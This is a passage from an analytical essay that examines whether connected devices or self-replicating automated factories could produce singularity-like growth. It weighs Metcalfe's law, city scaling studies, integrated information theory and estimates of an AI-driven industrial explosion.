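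Delays change the curve in a different way. Ord's example is a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Ord calls the time for one trip around such a loop its "generation time". In technology, he says, it can range from seconds, for adjusting the software around an AI model, to decades, for developing a successor to the most advanced process for printing chips.

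In the growth equation with p = 2, a = 1 per year and x = 1 at the start, x reaches infinity after exactly one year if growth is continuous. If each round of growth instead takes a full year, x increases by x² once a year. The sequence is then 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than three million, but x remains finite at every step. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model, in which any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it prevents a singularity, however large the exponent.

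Growth can reach infinity by a definite date only if the rounds shrink toward zero quickly enough that their total length is finite. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, then 1/4 and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and adding just one robot per round would produce a singularity. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink toward zero, but their total length has no limit, so there is no singularity.

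Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero, and this seems right for physical production. Concrete for a factory takes time to pour and set, and cutting metal takes time even if deciding where to cut takes none. Ord suggests that growth might instead accelerate while generations are getting shorter, settle into a faster exponential once they can get no shorter, and eventually level off. Suppose a network of factories expands by 50% in each generation, and automation cuts the length of a generation from two years to a minimum of six months. Yearly growth would rise from about 22% to 125% and stay there until the network ran short of something it needed.

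## Measuring what more connections add

People who expect a network's output to grow faster than its size usually base this on Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of members. A network with ten times as many members would then be worth a hundred times as much.

### Two formulas for the value of a network

Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet system for linking computers, made the argument around 1980 to persuade customers to buy bigger networks. He explains the arithmetic in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks* (Metcalfe, 2006). Each new member costs about the same to connect, so the total cost rises in proportion to n, the number of members. But each member can reach n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) possible connections, or roughly n². A network is therefore worth more than it costs once it has more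 than C/A members, where C is the cost of connecting one member and A is the value of one connection. Metcalfe calls this size the critical mass. An Ethernet card cost $5,000 in 1980 and $1,000 by 1982, so if a connection was worth $50, the critical mass fell from 100 members to 20.

This assumes that A is the same for every pair of members, and critics have mostly attacked that assumption. Odlyzko and Tilly (2005), in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, proposed that value grows in proportion to n·log(n). They gave the reasoning a year later in an article with Bob Briscoe, which textstream's *Metcalfe's Law is Wrong* (2006) quotes at length. Rank the people who send you email by how much they send. By a regularity called Zipf's law, the second person typically sends about half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. If value follows volume, everyone together is worth

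1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)

which is close to the natural logarithm of n plus a constant. Ten correspondents are worth 2.9 on this scale, a hundred are worth 5.2 and a thousand are worth 7.5. The last 900 people add about as much as the 90 before them. Each of the n members gets a value of roughly log(n), so the network as a whole is worth n·log(n).

The Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005) gives an example of the difference. Two separate networks have 1,048,576 members each. Under Metcalfe's law, merging them doubles their combined value. Under the n·log(n) formula, it adds only 5%. (The number is 2 multiplied by itself 20 times, so its logarithm to base 2 rises from 20 to 21 when the membership doubles.)

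The market research firm IoT Analytics (2026) counted 21.1 billion connected Internet of Things devices at the end of 2025. Doubling that number would multiply the network's value by 4 under Metcalfe's law, but by only 2.06 under the other formula, because the natural logarithm of n would rise only from about 23.8 to 24.5.

Under either formula, a network's value does not by itself increase the number of devices, n. Even if the devices were worth a trillion dollars to their owners, there would still be 21.1 billion of them next year unless somebody spent money on making and installing more. If the number added each year were always proportional to the network's value, and growth started at 14% a year, Metcalfe's law would produce a finite-time singularity, with n becoming infinite after about seven years. The n·log(n) formula would produce Ord's x·log(x) growth, which never reaches infinity.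 After ten years it would give 4.2 times as many devices as at the start, compared with 4.1 times under plain exponential growth.

### Tests on real networks

In his reply to critics, Metcalfe conceded that nobody had ever evaluated the law numerically, that it applied mostly to smaller networks near critical mass, and that A might fall once a network grew past some size, since people already got too much email. He also challenged the critics to prove their own formula with real data.

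Zhang and Xu (2023) tested the formulas in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*, using annual revenue as the value of each network and monthly active users as its size. Between 2013 and 2020, Facebook's users grew 2.3-fold, from 1.23 billion to 2.80 billion, and its revenue grew almost 11-fold, from $7.87 billion to $85.97 billion. For that growth in users, n² would predict about a 5-fold rise in revenue and n³ about a 12-fold rise. Over the whole period from 2004, the typical error, as a percentage of the range of the data, was 14.3% for n·log(n), 5.7% for n² and 2.6% for n³. For the Chinese company Tencent, n³ also fitted better than n², and n⁴ fitted slightly better still.

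*Metcalfe's Law*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, calls Odlyzko and Tilly's arguments "quite poor" and argues that data of this kind contradict them. The data do count against n·log(n) as a formula for these companies' revenue, but other things besides network size change over sixteen years. Tencent's users fell from 1.91 billion in 2018 to 1.89 billion in 2019, while its revenue rose by 19%. Any formula in which value depends only on size, and rises with it, would have predicted that revenue would fall. Van Hove (2016), in *Metcalfe's Law and Network Quality*, had already objected to an earlier study of the same two companies, arguing that size might not be the only thing driving their value.

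Facebook's revenue per user rose from about $9 in 2014 to $31 in 2020, but its cost per user also rose, from about $7 to $20. Zhang and Xu found that total costs followed a cube law too. This undermines Metcalfe's original argument that a large network pays off because its costs rise only in proportion to n. A company can also increase both spending and revenue per user without a larger network, so Facebook's increases may not have come from its size.

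Experiments can measure the value of a connection more directly. For *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. They asked how much money people would want to give up a platform for a month. To encourage serious answers, they told people that some of them would actually be paid to do it. The averages ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook. In one wave, people also named eight of their connections, four close and four others, and ranked them by value.

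Direct connections accounted for 8.1% to 23.7% of the value, depending on the platform. Connections to family members were worth more than connections to people known only online. This contradicts the assumption that all connections are equally valuable, but it doesn't show which formula is right. The rest of the value might still depend on how many people use the platform, for instance because a larger audience attracts more people who post.

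Some estimates fall between the two formulas. *Exchange Rate Determination for Cryptocurrency Mergers* lists a proposed law for Bitcoin with an exponent of about 1.69. Under that law, doubling the number of users would multiply value by about 3.2. Bitcoin's price also depends on what speculators expect others to pay, so this exponent is hard to apply to anything that does physical work.

A third formula, Reed's law, counts all the groups that members could form, not just pairs. A network of n members has about 2ⁿ possible groups, so each new member doubles its value. *ANet Patu-1* (2026) reports that networks of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) grow in value this way when they organise themselves into sub-networks. It also reports that a varied collection of cheap, weak models overtakes copies of a much stronger model as the number of models grows. This second result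 is plausible, since different models make different mistakes. But the doubling can't hold for long, because nearly all of the possible groups have no reason to form. If it applied to the Internet of Things, adding one light bulb to the 21.1 billion connected devices would double the value of the whole network.

### How many connections machines use

The same objection applies to pairs. The heated tank's controller needs readings from the tank's thermometer and perhaps from the boiler that supplies its steam. It could in principle exchange data with a refrigerator in another country, and Metcalfe's law gives that possible connection the same value as the others.

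Dutta, Ray and Clauset (2026), in *Scaling laws in empirical networks*, measured the connections in 254 real networks, ranging from about ten members to about ten million, and fitted a curve for each of four kinds of network. In technological networks, mostly computer networks of some sort, the average member had about 2.8·n^0.08 connections, where n is the number of members. That is about 5 connections in a network of a thousand members and about 10 in a network of ten million. If every member were connected to every other, the averages would be 999 and nearly ten million.

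The total number of connections therefore grows roughly as n^1.08, so doubling a network's size multiplies its connections by about 2.1, rather than the 4 that n² would give. In social networks the total grows slightly faster, with an exponent of 1.13. The data scattered widely around both curves, and they compare different networks rather than one network over time. A few connections can also be very valuable, but anyone applying n² to machines still has to explain why value should depend on connections that almost none of the machines have.

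Spending on connected systems shows no sign of growing as n² either. IoT Analytics estimates that the market for business uses of the Internet of Things grew by 13% in 2025, to $324 billion, and that the number of connected devices also grew by 13%. If spending followed n², it would have grown by about 28%. This is a rough test because it covers only one year, the device count includes household devices, and spending measures what companies pay for connected systems rather than what they gain from them.

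Mobile operators earned $18.4 billion from 4.1 billion cellular connections in 2024, or about $4.50 per connection, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025). China Mobile, the largest operator, had 44% of the connections but 17% of the revenue, which is about $1.70 per connection. AT&T had 4% of the connections and 12% of the revenue, or about $13.50 per connection. Prices differ between countries, but the worth of a connection also depends heavily on what it connects. A connected car, for example, uses more data than a water meter.

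Such figures can also understate value when competition lowers prices. In Analysys Mason's *IoT revenue growth slowed down in 2020*, every operator that disclosed its revenue from connected devices reported slower growth than the year before, although several were still increasing their connections by 20% a year or more. Operators had cut prices to compete, so some of the benefit went to their customers. A better test would compare similar factories before and after they connected their machines, and check whether the gain per machine was larger in the bigger factories.

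### Fifty billion devices by 2020

If the benefit of connecting each new device rose as the network grew, people should have installed devices faster and faster. Many forecasters expected this. In March 2010 Hans Vestberg, chief executive of the telecoms company Ericsson, told Fortune that there would be 50 billion connected devices by 2020, including pacemakers, cash registers and electricity meters (Mehta, *Ericsson CEO*, 2010). A year later the network equipment maker Cisco published the same number in a white paper by Dave Evans, *The Internet of Things* (2011). In 2012 IBM forecast a trillion devices by 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016).

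IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020) counted 21.7 billion connected devices of all kinds in 2020, less than half the number forecast. Of these, 10 billion were phones, laptops and other computers, and the other 11.7 billion were Internet of Things devices.

Counts of connected devices for the same year can differ by more than a factor of two. IEEE Spectrum reports that for 2016 the research firm Gartner estimated 6.4 billion, excluding phones, tablets and computers, while IHS Markit estimated 17.6 billion, including them. The method adds further uncertainty. Analysts usually add each year's sales to those of earlier years, subtract a share for discarded devices, and may then have to guess how many were ever connected. An analyst at IHS Markit thought that 90% of communications devices were switched on, but perhaps only half of the internet-capable gadgets in cars.

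In *The Internet of Things Myth part 1*, Hatton (2020) recalls that in 2011 his own firm, Machina Research, made a more accurate forecast of 12 billion devices, but the larger number got the headlines. He blames the shortfall partly on products that few people needed, such as connected wine bottles and dental floss, and partly on a mistaken analogy with software. People replace a phone every two or three years but expect a lighting system to last much longer. Installation was slow even where governments required the devices, and the European Union was 200 million smart meters short of its original targets. Janna Anderson, who helped survey more than 1,600 experts about the Internet of Things, found that people with a financial interest in the technology were more likely to make high forecasts.

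More recent forecasts are lower, and in them growth slows over time. IoT Business News published IoT Analytics' figures in autumn 2025: 18.5 billion devices in 2024, 21.1 billion in 2025, 39 billion in 2030 and more than 50 billion by 2035. The table gives the growth rates these figures imply, taking the 2035 figure as exactly 50 billion.

| Period | Devices, billions | Growth per year | Doubling time |
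|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 | 18.5 to 21.1 | 14% | 5.3 years |
| 2025 to 2030 | 21.1 to 39 | 13% | 5.6 years |
| 2030 to 2035 | 39 to 50 | 5% | 14 years |

If the number of devices kept growing by 13% a year after 2030, it would reach about 72 billion in 2035. IoT Analytics expects fewer because there will be fewer unconnected things left that are worth connecting. On that reasoning, the return from adding connections shrinks as the network grows.

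The firm reported growth of 9% in 2021, 12% in 2024 and 14% in 2025, but these figures are weak evidence of runaway growth. Its January 2026 report put growth in 2025 at 13%, with the same total of 21.1 billion. A change of about 1% in the estimate for 2024 would explain the difference, so the rise in the growth rate from 2024 to 2025 may be only rounding or revision. The low figure for 2021 also followed the first year of the pandemic.

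The forecasts for 2030 and 2035 also deserve some doubt. IoT Analytics' 2018 forecast for 2025 was only about 400 million too high, but its 2020 forecast of 30 billion, reported in IoT Business News' *Global IoT device connections to reach 11.7 billion in 2020*, was almost 9 billion too high. GSMA Intelligence's *IoT Connections Forecast* (2020) came closer with 24 billion. All three forecasts were too high, so they give no particular reason to expect faster growth than IoT Analytics now predicts.

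### Cities as evidence of increasing returns

The best evidence that returns can grow with the size of a network comes from cities. Researchers fit the equation Y = Y0·P^β, where P is a city's population, Y is a quantity such as its total wages, and Y0 and β are constants. *Geometry and Geography of Complex Networks* (2025) explains that if β is above 1, Y grows faster than the population, which researchers call superlinear scaling.

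The physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West and three co-authors published the best-known results in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), using data from the United States, China and Europe. The exponent was 1.27 for new patents in American cities and 1.12 for total wages. A city twice as large as another would therefore have about 2.4 times as many new patents and 2.2 times the wage bill, or 21% more patents and 9% more pay per person. Serious crime also grew faster than population, with an exponent of 1.16. The number of homes grew in step with population, while petrol stations grew more slowly, with an exponent of 0.77.

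Bettencourt and colleagues then asked what would happen if a city used its output to grow. Some of the output has to maintain the people already there, and the rest can support new ones:

dN/dt = (Y0/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

Here N is the population, R is the amount of resources needed each year to maintain one person, and E is the amount needed to add one. If β is above 1 and output exceeds upkeep at the start, the gap between the first term and the second keeps widening, and N reaches infinity in a finite time. A real city would run short of resources first and then stagnate or collapse.

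A major innovation can postpone the crisis by changing the equation's constants. But the city is bigger by then, and a bigger city reaches its next crisis sooner. With an exponent of 1.15 and the same constants, and ignoring upkeep, a city of two million has about 10% less time than a city of one million. The time between innovations must therefore keep shrinking. The equation gives the date by which the city needs each innovation, but it does not explain where the innovations come from.

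Other researchers have disputed the exponents. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2015), Arcaute and colleagues used population density and commuting to draw the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in thousands of ways. Most of their indicators grew roughly in proportion to population wherever they put the boundaries. Where growth was not proportional, the exponent varied considerably with the boundaries.

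The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011) that a graph of total output against population will look like a tight fit even if output per person varies a lot, because large cities have larger totals of almost everything. When he reanalysed American data per person, size explained relatively little of the variation, and a logarithmic curve fit as well as a power law. Larger cities also had more of certain high-paying service industries, which accounted for the remaining effect of size. Leitão and colleagues found in *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016) that whether researchers conclude an exponent differs from 1 can depend on what they assume about random variation between cities.

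These objections don't rule out some real benefit from size. They weaken the case for a singularity more, because the singularity disappears if the true exponent is 1. The equation also applies an exponent measured across many cities to the growth of a single city, but small cities may be poorer than large ones for reasons that would not change if they grew.

The result probably does not carry over to machines. The usual explanation is that people in large cities meet more people, and some of those meetings lead to new ideas or better jobs. A person who hears a good idea can adapt it to a different problem, but a temperature sensor connected to a hundred more devices still only measures temperature. Larger cities also have less physical equipment per person. In German data, Bettencourt and colleagues found exponents below 1 for both the length of electrical cable (0.87) and the area of road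 surface (0.83). This is a gain in efficiency, but it does not show that equipment becomes more inventive as more is added.

Machines that share what they learn might be closer to people in this respect. If one robot finds a better way to grip a part and every other robot can copy the program, the discovery is worth more in a larger fleet. But the fleet would have to keep making discoveries at a rising rate per robot, and a thousand identical robots doing the same job may mostly discover the same things.

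### Whether a large enough network could wake up

In Vinge's Digital Gaia scenario, the network itself has to be superhuman, so large gains from adding connections would not be enough. One could argue that because a brain is a very large number of simple connected parts, enough connected devices might become something like a brain.

The neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, give a good reason to doubt that a large number of parts is enough. They consider a one-megapixel digital camera whose million light sensors, called photodiodes, can each be on or off. The chip has 2^1,000,000 possible states, enough to assign a different one to every frame of every film that anyone could ever make. Yet each photodiode works independently of the rest, so "a million photodiodes are collectively no smarter than one photodiode". Cutting the chip into separate pieces would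 not change what any photodiode did, whereas cutting the connections between parts of a brain would have disastrous effects.

Tononi's theory measures this difference with a quantity called Φ (phi), the information that a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. In a sidebar to the article in IEEE Spectrum, he assigns 1 bit of integrated information to a single photodiode and 0 to the entire camera chip. Scientific American's *A Test for Consciousness* adds that Φ is low if all the parts do the same thing. It is high only if the parts are specialised and affect one another. The cerebellum, at the base of the brain, has more neurons than any other part, but people can suffer widespread damage to it and remain conscious. Tononi attributes this to its structure of many small modules that hardly interact.

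Much of the Internet of Things resembles the camera. A water meter in Madrid and a parking sensor in Oslo report to different companies, and removing one would not change how the other behaves. Power grids are more integrated, since a change in one station's output affects the others. Engineers often prefer to keep systems separate, partly so that a failure in one does not spread.

The camera example defeats the argument from numbers but does not rule out Digital Gaia, because Koch and Tononi were writing about consciousness, while Vinge's definition requires only that the network be effective. Koch and Tononi also proposed a test in which a machine describes what is happening in a picture, such as a frame from a film of a shop robbery. In 2008 no machine came close to passing. Current AI models can describe such a scene quite well, whether or not they are conscious. They learned to do this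 through training on large collections of images and text, and adding photodiodes to the camera would not have helped.

The theory is also controversial. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that it implies a simple error-correcting circuit would be far more conscious than any person if it were large enough. Tononi wrote a 14-page reply. If Aaronson is right, a high Φ does not show that a network has a mind. Even then, a million parts that never affect one another cannot solve a problem together. This simpler point about the camera doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness.

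Heylighen, whose model of self-reinforcing innovation described people building on one another's work, is among those who think a network can act as a single mind. His "global brain" consists of people, their computers and the links between them. Links can strengthen when people use them often and weaken when people ignore them, much as connections between neurons do. If many engineers who read a web page about faulty valves go on to one about water quality, the website might start recommending the second page to readers of the first. The next engineer then benefits from an association that no single person wrote down, and that would vanish if someone split the network into separate computers.

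This is a fair answer to the camera example, because the parts of such a network do affect one another. It also fits science and markets, where a group can solve problems too large for any of its members. But the engineers in the example do the reading and make the connection between valves and water. The global brain is therefore closer to a computer network together with its users, another of the paths Vinge described in 1993, than to Digital Gaia. Most connected devices could not take the engineers' place. IoT Analytics estimates that fewer than 1% of them had a dedicated AI chip at the end of 2025, though it expects that share to rise quickly. A device without such a chip can still send its data to an AI model in a data centre, but then the network's intelligence depends much more on the model than on the number of devices.

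## Estimating how fast machines could build more machines

Machines could also multiply by building more machines, whether or not they gain anything from being connected. Today a company that wants to double its output needs new workers as well as new factories, and the workforce grows slowly. If robots did all the work, factories could build the robots they needed, and labour would no longer limit production.

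### Von Neumann's expanding economy

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, John von Neumann (1945) worked out how fast an economy can grow when it makes its goods from one another and reinvests the surplus. He first presented the model at Princeton in 1932. Each process in the model takes one unit of time, using up fixed amounts of some goods and producing fixed amounts of others.

Suppose an economy has only two goods, robots and steel, and a robot wears out after a year. In that year it can either make 2 tonnes of steel or turn 1 tonne of steel into 4 new robots. An owner starts with 200 robots and 100 tonnes of steel. If 100 robots make steel and the other 100 make robots, the year ends with 200 tonnes of steel and 400 robots. Both goods have doubled, so the owner can repeat the plan at twice the scale. If 120 robots had made steel instead, the other 80 would have built only 320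 robots, an increase of 60%, and 20 tonnes of the original steel would have gone unused.

For an economy with any number of goods, the model requires that for each good

α·(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …) ≤ b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the scales at which the processes run. The a's are the amounts of the good that each process uses, the b's are the amounts it produces, and α is the factor by which the whole economy expands. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists and that α has only one value, which is 2 in the example. Growth is exponential because α stays the same however large the economy becomes.

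The proof requires strong assumptions. Doubling the inputs of a process must double its output. Everything beyond the necessities of life must go back into production, and both labour and natural resources must be able to expand without limit. Full automation would roughly satisfy the condition on labour, but ore, fuel and land would still be limited.

### Binder's calculation for the United States

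In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, applies the model to real data. Binder assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, has taken over all the labour in production, and that technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017. That is the year of the latest detailed US input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from each of the others. Companion tables record the machines and buildings each industry holds.

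Suppose a single industry uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 5 cents of equipment for each dollar of yearly output, leaving a surplus of 45 cents. If it also needs 75 cents' worth of machines and buildings for each dollar of yearly output, the surplus can expand capacity at a rate of 0.45/0.75, or 0.6 a year. With continuous compounding, output doubles in about 14 months. Binder does the same calculation for all industries at once and looks for the mix in which every industry grows at the same rate, as robots and steel did in the earlier example.

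The estimated doubling time for output is roughly one year, or well under two years once construction delays are included. Binder's more technical series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives the steps behind this estimate. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times, and each row adds one more factor that slows growth to those in the rows above.

| Included in the calculation | Doubling time with today's operating hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
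|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed by people | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

In an economy growing this fast, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to almost 20%. Robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4%, and data centres 0.5%. Most of the effort would go into the metal, buildings and machine tools that robots need.

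Binder argues that robots would be so cheap that their price would hardly matter. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of work around the clock. The arithmetic is right, but six weeks is not how long robots would take to double in number. A robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factories, mines and power stations that produced it. The $30 wage also reflects a shortage of human workers, and that shortage would disappear as robots multiplied.

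His technical tables seem to contradict his claim that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect the growth rate significantly. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker takes ten times as much computing, the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's operating hours. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards, but considerably slower than in his original estimate.

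The calculation has some support from a forecast by the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But he was forecasting five years ahead in a familiar kind of economy, whereas Binder has to assume that the recipes of 2017 would still hold in an economy where machinery had sixteen times its present share. Tables for other rich countries give similar growth rates, which suggests that the result is not specific to the United States, though comparing countries would not reveal a mistake in the method itself.

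### How much of the output goes back

Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder thinks an automated economy would reinvest much more, because it could staff whatever it built, and calculates that one reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Growth is proportional to the share reinvested, so full reinvestment would cut the doubling time to ten months. That is close to his figure for plants running day and night, before accounting for construction delays and costlier fuel. With those included, the doubling time is likely to exceed two years, as the last row of the table shows.

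In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader asked who would buy all these goods, since everything today ultimately exists because some person wants it: "Who is buying a car every other day?" Other readers replied that the machines' owners might keep expanding them for an arms race or to remake the world according to an ideology. Binder also relies on competition. If two countries start level and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the production after two years.

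Rivalry might well have that effect, but that is a prediction about politics, and the input-output tables contain no evidence for it. Von Neumann's model assumes full reinvestment. If people kept reinvesting a fifth of what they produced, a one-year doubling time would become five years.

### Getting there from today's economy

The yearly doubling applies only after the economy has acquired the right mix of industries. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long that would take, starting from today's factories and keeping people's consumption at its present level. Binder measures progress by energy production, because everything else needs it, and power stations are slow to expand.

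With today's operating hours, energy production doubles after 4.3 years, again after another 1.9 years, and a third time after another 1.5 years. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Construction delays would lengthen these times, while running plants day and night would shorten them.

Those three intervals shrink because the economy begins with too few machine factories and too many shops and offices. As it corrects the imbalance, the doubling time settles at about 1.3 years. Binder's industrial explosion is therefore exponential, although those three intervals alone could look like the start of a finite-time singularity. Ten doublings would multiply output about a thousandfold, easily enough for a singularity in Ulam's sense.

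Binder expects technology to improve and therefore calls the estimate conservative. The estimate is conservative about technology, but it also assumes complete automation and no prohibitions, and it gives the maximum rate for the methods it assumes. The actual rate could therefore be lower.

### Three stages and a shrinking doubling time

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough Forethought research note by Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar, does account for improvements in technology. It divides the process into three stages.

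In the first, AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones while software gave each of them their next task and coordinated the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better workers could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again, raising output about tenfold in total. This is a one-time gain, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

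The second stage consists of factories in which AI-directed robots do all the physical work, including making robots. The factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Together they could reproduce the whole set of factories and machines, so no single robot would need to copy itself. *Toward deep automation* similarly argues that machines making machines need not involve large numbers of humanoid robots. In the third stage, very small machines build things at the atomic scale. Davidson and Hadshar think these could eventually double within days or weeks, as fruit flies do in good conditions.

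They estimate in two ways that the first doubling in the second stage would take about a year. The first starts with American factories, which produce goods worth about half of their physical capital each year. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which good management by AI might halve. The second starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, and so pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because new factories are expensive and would cost far more to build in weeks, then shorten it again to allow for free AI labour.

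The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks because the two estimates are not independent. Forethought thanks him for suggesting the method based on factory capital. The note also gives two different estimates of the first doubling time, "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the acceleration from the number of times production must double before a product's cost halves. Published figures range from 1 to 10 doublings for chemicals and from 2 to 10 for energy technologies, with 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips, a well-known exception, needed only 0.2. For robots, they have only one estimate, from an investment firm that did not publish its raw data. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

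Suppose the first doubling takes one year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, the next three take nine months, and so on. The total, 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, approaches six years but never exceeds it. The table compares this with a doubling time that stays at one year.

| Years since the start | Growth if doubling times halve after every three doublings | Growth if every doubling takes one year |
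|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 4.5 | 64 times | 23 times |
| 5.25 | 512 times | 38 times |
| 5.6 | 4,096 times | 49 times |
| 6 | infinite | 64 times |

This is a finite-time singularity. It corresponds to an exponent p of about 1.33 in the growth equation, compared with exactly 1 for Binder's economy. The date depends heavily on the inputs. If the growth rate doubled after each doubling of the robots, the singularity would arrive in two years instead of six. If the growth rate took five doublings of the robots to double, it would arrive in ten. If the first doubling of the robots took three years instead of one, the six years would become eighteen.

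Energy would eventually limit the number of robots. Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used as much energy as a human body. Growing from 100,000 robots to that number would take 30 doublings. On the accelerating schedule, the last 15 of them would take about ten weeks in total.

The total time then depends on how short a doubling can get. If a doubling could never take less than six and a half weeks, roughly as fast as rats can double their numbers, the 30 doublings would take almost eight years. If it could never take less than six months, which is about the record for building a large factory, they would take 16 and a half years. With no acceleration, they would take 30 years.

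Cheaper robots don't shorten construction, and this weakens the assumption that halving their cost doubles their growth rate. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows why with a simple equation:

g = a·e^(−gL)

Here a is the growth rate the economy would have if new machines started work immediately, L is the delay before they do, and g is the rate it actually achieves. If the delay is six months and a is 0.8, the economy grows at a rate of 0.59 per year. Doubling a to 1.6 raises g only to 0.98, and doubling a again to 3.2 raises g to 1.51. To keep halving the doubling time, the robots would have to keep cutting construction times as well as costs.

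Binder nevertheless thinks that known methods could bring the doubling time down to between four and eight months. Factories without people don't need offices, canteens or cabs in their vehicles. If everything doubles in a year, owners would prefer cheap equipment that wears out sooner to machines that last thirty years. Some old methods might return. A steel mill of 1947 employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne, which would be an advantage if labour cost almost nothing. Binder admits that several of these effects are uncertain. His range is for a maximum rate that would again be constant, so even the faster estimate describes exponential growth.

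### Robot production today

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) start from existing factories. They estimate how many robots of each type the world produced in 2025 and how quickly yearly production had been doubling.

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
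| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The figure for humanoids stands out, but Denain and Rivière don't trust it as a trend. The number of humanoids is tiny, and most buyers want them for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Robotic arms already do a great deal of factory work, but their production is growing the most slowly.

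A sudden leap in what robots could do would raise demand for them, so Denain and Rivière looked at how fast production grew in earlier emergencies. In the Second World War, the yearly growth of American fighter production went from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, and that of Soviet tank production from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar push today would imply doubling times of 10 to 16 months for robot arms, drones and wheeled robots, and 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots. These cases might be too optimistic, because governments at war can order whole industries to change what they make. But a robot that could replace most manual labour would be worth far more than any product in the comparison.

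With unlimited money, a new factory might open in six to nine months in China, but most Western countries need two years or more. Converting an existing car factory takes six to ten months in the United States.

The scarcest parts are precision gear reducers, which turn the fast, weak rotation of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers each year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if nobody else bought any. At the present pace, humanoid production would reach that limit in about two and a half years.

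This limit can rise, since reducers don't need the clean rooms that chips do and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could multiply supply by 10 to 30. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

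Binder checks his model, which passes 20 million robots after about four years, against these figures. The two are broadly comparable, but the check covers only the early years. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and workers run everything. They deliberately leave out robots building robots, which they expect to matter later, once many capable robots are at work. Their study is therefore not evidence for or against a yearly doubling of the whole economy.

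Labour doesn't limit the first wave of machines. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, not counting those who make the parts. A country could easily find that many workers. Labour would become a constraint much later, when there were far more machines than the population could staff.

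### Mines, fuel and chips

Faster growth would use up the best ores sooner. Binder argues that this would slow the economy very little, even if mining became much more expensive, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. He estimates that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. Together these changes would lower a growth rate of 0.79 a year by about 0.02.

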